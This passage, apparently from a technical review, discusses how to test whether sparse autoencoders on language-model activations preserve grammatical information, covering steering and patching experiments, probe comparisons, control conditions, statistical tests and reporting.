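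In the translation test, the model translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while the researchers set a single latent to a multiple of its highest observed value. They left the reconstruction error in place and changed only the last token's activation at each step. They then ran the finished translations through the unaltered model and used the probes to check which properties had changed, testing 64 examples per setting. Changing one latent was often enough to turn, for instance, a masculine pronoun into a feminine one, but for some properties it often failed. Properties that the intervention didn't target rarely changed.

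The low rate of side effects is less impressive than it sounds because it includes translations in which the steering had no effect, so a latent that never did anything would have a perfect score. The steering also needed separate tuning for each property and language, and sometimes produced nonsense. The results show that the model responds to these directions when a researcher exaggerates their values, but they are weaker evidence that the model relies on the directions at their ordinary values.

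In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied a broader set of linguistic features, 145 in English and Chinese, from plural nouns to politeness. For each feature, they collected 50 sentences that contain it and 50 minimally edited versions that don't. They looked for latents in Llama 3.1 8B that turn on when the feature is present and off when an edit removes it. For a handful of features, they then set latents to 10 or to zero during generation, and GPT-4o judged whether the feature became more or less prominent in the output.

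Let a be the success rate for raising the chosen latents and a₀ the rate for random ones, and let b and b₀ be the rates for zeroing them. The intervention score is the harmonic mean of

(a − a₀) / (1 − a₀) and (b − b₀) / b

with a penalty if either is negative. The published rates, in per cent, are these:

| Feature | Raised | Random raised | Zeroed | Random zeroed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
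| Past tense | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 | 8.3 |
| Linking verb | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 | 22.9 |
| Causality | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 | 12.0 |
| Simile | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 | 6.9 |
| Politeness | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 | 46.9 |

Jing and colleagues' results for the two grammatical features, past tense and linking verbs, are too weak to support their claim that all the features show clear causal effects. They describe 50 runs per feature, but every rate in the table is a multiple of 4%, as it would be with 25. With 25 runs, raising the past-tense latents would have succeeded three times, against one for random latents, and zeroing them 12 times, against 11. Even with 50 runs, these differences could be due to chance. Raising the linking-verb latents has a larger effect, but zeroing them has hardly more effect than zeroing random ones.

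The random controls also suggest that the judge, GPT-4o, is noisy. In a sparse code most latents are zero at any given token, so zeroing random ones should usually change little. GPT-4o still judged the feature less prominent in 20% to 52% of the resulting outputs. Counting verb forms or comparing their probabilities, as in the agreement experiments, avoids this problem.

### What a failed intervention shows

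Jing and colleagues suggest that zeroing a latent had little effect because other latents compensated. The constraint-violation study gives other possible reasons for its negative result: its score may have missed the right latents, the SAE may have absorbed them into others, or the information may be spread over several layers. A failed intervention doesn't show which of these explanations is right, or whether the SAE lost the grammatical information altogether.

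Patching larger parts of the activation can narrow this down. Suppose changing one latent doesn't affect the choice between "is" and "are". The researcher can take a singular and a plural version of the sentence and swap all the latents at that point, then only the reconstruction error, then the whole activation. In the simplest cases, the verb preference would respond as follows:

| What the researcher swaps | Number is missing from the latents | Number is spread over many latents | Number reaches the verb by another route |
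|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | No change | Little change | Little change |
| All latents | Little change | Large change | Little change |
| Reconstruction error | Large change | Little change | Little change |
| Whole activation | Large change | Large change | Little change |

Only the pattern in the second column is evidence that the SAE has lost grammar the model uses. If swapping the whole activation has little effect, the experiment can't test the SAE, because the model doesn't depend on that activation to choose the verb. Swapping the residual stream at every token of a layer ensures that the information can't reach the verb prediction by another route. Real results will often be mixed. For instance, an SAE that shrinks its latents leaves some of the signal in the error, so swapping the latents and swapping the error would each have an effect.

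If adding a latent changes the verb but removing it doesn't, other parts of the model probably hold the same information. In Menon and colleagues' artificial language, for example, the model still counted correctly whatever the value of the counting latent. If removing a latent changes the verb but adding it doesn't, the model may need several latents together, as Pythia seems to for plurals. Solinsky and Pakhomov found pairs of latents that behaved almost identically, and suspect that their SAEs split single features in two. Removing only one latent from such a pair would understate how much the model uses the feature.

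A poor search method can also miss latents that the model uses. Solinsky and Pakhomov's gradient method missed important embedding latents in Gemma and Llama, which they found only by testing every latent. Even an exhaustive test failed to find latents that make a particular attention head in Pythia connect the end of a clause to its subject. For this test, they used an SAE trained on the head's queries and keys, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens it copies from. Removing a single latent from the query weakened the transfer of grammatical number by more than half for 11.0% of the latents, compared with 11.6% of random directions. The latents were therefore no better than chance, although SAEs of this kind reconstructed queries and keys exceptionally well.

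## How should a test of preservation be designed and reported?

Several of the experiments so far left out a comparison needed to interpret their results. Cho and colleagues trained probes on reconstructions but published no scores for the original activations. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* ran its BLiMP interventions only with the SAE in place. Both missing comparisons would take little work to add. A sound test needs such comparisons, enough sentences, and a limit on acceptable loss set in advance.

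### The procedure in order

1. Decide which of the four senses of preservation to test. The steps below cover probes on x̂, probes on z and behaviour after splicing, but not the claim about particular latents, which requires editing them.
2. Fix the model, the layer, and the SAE's width and sparsity before looking at any grammar scores on x̂. Choose a layer where a probe on x clearly beats the trivial baseline, since otherwise there is almost nothing to lose.
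3. Choose a single-sentence test, such as CoLA, and a minimal-pair test, such as BLiMP. Keep only the pairs whose two sentences have the same number of tokens.
4. Divide the single sentences into training, validation and test sets once, and use the same division for every probe. Linguistics papers often list near-identical examples side by side, so keep all the sentences from one publication in the same set.
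5. Train separate probes on x, z and x̂. Pool the tokens in the same way each time, and choose each probe's regularization strength and cutoff from the same options on the validation set. The best strength will probably differ, because z can have 40 times as many entries as x.
6. Apply the probe trained on x to x̂ without retraining it.
7. Splice x̂ into the model at every token. Record the preference margin for each minimal pair before and after.
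8. Run the comparison conditions on the same sentences, and break down the results by grammatical phenomenon and by SAE seed.

Engels and colleagues found that large and small SAEs tend to fail in the same places, so testing several widths adds less evidence than it seems to.

### Retraining the probe or reusing it

A probe retrained on x̂ shows whether the information can still be decoded linearly. Applying the probe trained on x to x̂ without retraining shows whether the information still lies along the same directions and is about as strong. The second test is closer to how the model's later layers use x̂, because their weights are also not retrained on it.

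Reporting a reused probe's AUC helps to distinguish a misplaced cutoff from a loss of information. Suppose a probe on x computes log-odds of 0.85 + 4s, where s is +1 for acceptable sentences and −1 for unacceptable ones. It gives 4.85 or −3.15, so it is always right. If the SAE shrinks s to ±0.1, the reused probe gives 1.25 or 0.45 and accepts every sentence, because both values are positive. Its AUC would still be 1, and a retrained probe would still be right every time.

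| Probe retrained on x̂ | Probe reused from x | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High score | High score | The information survives in the same form |
| High score | Low score | The SAE has rescaled or moved the information |
| Low score | High score | The retrained probe has overfitted |
| Low score | Low score | The SAE has lost the information or made it hard for a linear probe to read |

The third row follows because the reused probe is a linear probe on x̂, so the best such probe must do at least as well. The same check works for z, since any linear probe on x̂ can be rewritten as one on z.

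### What each comparison rules out

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Input embeddings | The probe only needs to know which words are present |
| SAE with random weights | Almost any wide, sparse code would do as well |
| Mean activation | The model gets pairs right without information from this layer |
| Noise as large as the SAE's error | Any error of this size would do the same damage |
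| PCA | Any comparable compression would lose as much |
| x̂ plus its error | The splicing code has a bug |

For CoLA, the embedding probe should use the average of the sentence's token embeddings, because the last token is usually a full stop. The average gives the probe information about which words are in the sentence but not their order.

Replacing every residual-stream activation at a layer with the mean activation deletes everything the model has computed about the sentence up to that layer. The later layers then predict the same next-token probabilities at every position, so the model assigns a higher probability to whichever sentence has tokens with higher fixed probabilities. The resulting accuracy need not be 50%. If the grammatical sentences in one BLiMP set usually contain the more common verb form, accuracy could be well above 50%, and the experimenter should subtract that higher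 accuracy instead.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) proposes three partly random SAEs as controls. The first has random decoder directions that stay fixed while the rest of the SAE trains. The second has fixed random encoder directions instead. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows the results on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with about 160 active latents per token. The probes use the one or five latents that best separate the classes. The editing score measures whether swapping latents changes one fact about, say, a city without changing others.

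| SAE | Variance explained | Probe, one latent | Probe, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the controls match fully trained SAEs. In their significance tests across models and layers, the trained SAEs did better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with only three seeds each. The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part 0.6 times its length, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about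 0.02.

The controls are still useful, because the gaps are so small that a good probe score alone is weak evidence of learned features. None of the probing tasks concerned grammar, so an experimenter would have to train the controls and run the grammar tests on them. If a probe did equally well on a frozen SAE, the trained SAE could still preserve grammar, but the score would not be evidence that it had learned grammatical features in training. It is safer to use more than one control, because a single control may be too easy to beat. In one setting on Llama 3 8B, a frozen decoder explained none of the variance, so almost any SAE would do better.

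The experimenter should match the noise to real activations, as Lee and Heimersheim did. The simplest way is to take the noise's direction from the difference between two real activations. In their tests, this had almost the same effect as using covariance-matched random vectors. They also found that errors from sparser SAEs changed GPT-2's predictions more than errors of the same length from less sparse ones, so a result at one sparsity level may not hold at another.

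PCA keeps the directions along which activations vary most and discards the rest. Matching the number of PCA components to the number of active latents gives the SAE an advantage, because the SAE can use different directions for each token. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 64 PCA components left 54% of the variance in GPT-2's activations unexplained, compared with 14% for an SAE with 64 active latents. (Both figures exclude the largest component.) The experimenter should therefore also try PCA with enough components to match the SAE's squared error. If PCA then preserves more grammar than the SAE, the SAE's error damages grammar more than a PCA error of the same size.

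Adding the error back to x̂ gives x, so the model must return to its original score. If it doesn't, the experimenter may have used the wrong layer or forgotten to undo a normalization. At low precision, though, rounding can flip a few nearly tied pairs.

### Is the drop real, and is it small?

Suppose that a probe gets 800 of 1,000 sentences right from x and 730 from x̂. (These numbers are invented.) It has lost 110 correct answers and gained 40, for a net loss of 7 percentage points. With b answers lost, c gained and n sentences, the standard error of the loss is

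√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(150 − 4.9) / 1,000 = 0.012

or 1.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 4.6 to 9.4 points. Treating the scores as if they came from different sentences would give a wider interval, from 3.3 to 10.7.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the loss. It ignores the 850 sentences on which the two probes are both right or both wrong. If the SAE had no overall effect, each of the 150 changed answers would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, as in a coin toss. The test statistic is

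(b − c)² / (b + c) = 4,900 / 150 = 32.7

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a value of 32.7 or more would occur by chance about once in 100 million experiments. When fewer than about 25 answers change, computing the coin-toss probability exactly is better. Since most of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, the experimenter should also count losses and gains separately for each class. Otherwise, gains on acceptable sentences can hide losses on unacceptable ones.

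A claim of preservation needs an equivalence margin as well, say 2 points. The data support the claim if the whole interval for the loss lies below the margin. Here are four possible results on 1,000 sentences:

| Lost | Gained | Net loss (points) | 95% interval | p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 40 | 7.0 | 4.6 to 9.4 | < 0.001 | The loss exceeds the margin |
| 80 | 70 | 1.0 | −1.4 to 3.4 | 0.41 | Undecided |
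| 30 | 28 | 0.2 | −1.3 to 1.7 | 0.79 | Any loss is below the margin |
| 12 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.01 | There is a loss, but it is below the margin |

The results with 80 and with 30 lost answers both show "no significant drop", but only the one with 30 supports a claim of preservation. The result with 12 lost answers also supports that claim, even though its drop is significant. The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always find one that the SAE passes. The margin should also be small compared with the advantage of the probe on x over the majority baseline.

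CoLA is small for this purpose. Its out-of-domain development set has 516 sentences, so an accuracy near 0.75 is uncertain by

1.96 · √(0.75 · 0.25 / 516) = 0.037

or 3.7 points either way. A paired comparison does a little better. If 15% of the answers change, the loss is uncertain by about 3.3 points, which is still more than the margin. Even with no net loss, the interval would fit under the margin only if about 27 answers or fewer changed. With 15% of answers changing and no true loss, an experimenter would need about 2,900 sentences for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 2 points.

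On BLiMP, testing each of the 67 sets at the 5% level would produce about three false positives even if the SAE changed nothing on average. Dividing the threshold by 67 prevents most of them. Reporting each set still matters, because the SAE may preserve rare constructions least well. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. All four SAE designs they trained explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all common ones.

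These intervals account for variation from the choice of sentences but not from the SAE's random seed. That is enough for a claim about one released SAE, but a claim about a type of SAE needs several seeds, especially if it concerns particular latents. The research group EleutherAI trained two top-k SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights and found that they shared about 53% of their features. A flat loss curve also doesn't show that the latents have stopped changing. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, the reconstruction loss of SAEs for a small arithmetic model levelled off by epoch 20, but the features of different seeds kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs.

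### Length, vocabulary and labels

A probe may rely on sentence length, or on words that happen to be common in one publication's unacceptable examples. If the SAE preserves these cues, the probe's score can stay high even when syntactic information is lost. The experimenter can train one probe on length alone and another on averaged embeddings, then use the better one as the baseline for the retained share. Minimal pairs of equal length remove most such cues because the two sentences in each pair share nearly all their words.

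Mistaken labels can also produce apparent losses and gains. Rechecking a whole test set is slow, but only the sentences on which the probe's answer changed affect the net loss. In the example, there are 150 such sentences out of 1,000. Native speakers can judge those again without being told which ones the probe got right.

### Massive activations and the first token

In many models a few tokens, usually including the first, have activations far larger than the rest. Attention heads direct attention to these tokens when they don't need it elsewhere. Delisle and Tan show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these massive activations distort the usual SAE evaluations. In the middle of GPT-2, 97% of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). In Qwen 2.5 7B, the figure is 99.9%.

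SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. If w is its share of the variance, then

unexplained share of all variance ≈ (1 − w) · unexplained share outside PC1

The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen explain 99.96% of the variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1) unexplained. In Pythia 1.4B, PC1 follows the overall size of the activation almost exactly, so most grammatical information is probably outside it. Losing that information would then barely increase the total squared error.

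Massive activations also affect which latents look important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they deleted each one. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with 27 of a random 50. This is because a top-k SAE can build PC1 equally well from many different combinations of latents.

This ranking affected the result of a grammar test. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from the top 50 and replaced their values with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number. The test succeeded if the model switched between "is" and "are", but did not switch when only another noun had changed. In Pythia 1.4B, the success rate was zero with the original ranking. It rose to 32% when they dropped the latents aligned with PC1 from the ranking and left the SAE unchanged. A researcher who used the original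 ranking might have concluded that the SAE had lost the subject's number.

Their main repair is to send PC1 around the SAE. With x as the activation minus its mean and v as the unit vector along PC1, the reconstruction is

x̂ = SAE(x − (v · x)v) + (v · x)v

In the models with unstable rankings, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred with another seed from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It reduced the damage from splicing by 44% in Qwen and by about 1–11% in eight other models. But one number per token now bypasses the SAE, so a splicing test needs another baseline, in which the model receives only the mean and the PC1 part.

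The problem seems small for probes on averaged vectors. On sentiment, topic and emotion tasks, the repair changed the average accuracy of probes on 20 latents by less than one point in every model. But Delisle and Tan did not test acceptability, and they averaged over up to 64 tokens. The first token makes up more of the average in a 12-token sentence, so the problem could be larger there.

The simplest precaution is to leave the first token out of the average. In a left-to-right model, its activation contains no information about the words that follow. Leaving it out reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, if Llama's input begins with the usual start marker. But the share is still 92% in Pythia 1.4B and 99.7% in Qwen, where other tokens have massive activations too. For these models, the experimenter can also remove PC1 from both x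 and x̂ before averaging and report whether the scores change.

Splicing needs similar care, because some SAE developers exclude massive activations from training. When Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE this way and spliced it in at every token, the model's loss was 5.3 nats, compared with 4.1 for an ordinary SAE. With such an SAE, it makes sense to keep the original activations at tokens with massive activations. This is harmless if the only such token is a start marker, but if one is a word in the sentence, grammatical information can bypass the SAE there.

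### What to report

| Part of the experiment | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Sense of preservation tested; equivalence margin and when it was fixed |
| SAE | Model, layer, width, number of active latents, training text and length, seeds |
| Data | Number of sentences, class shares, division into sets, pooling, treatment of the first token |
| Probes | Recall for each class and AUC on x, z and x̂, and for the probe reused from x |
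| Splicing | Accuracy and average margin before and after, for each phenomenon |
| Comparisons | The same scores for each comparison condition |
| Change | Answers lost and gained, net loss with its interval, and retained share |
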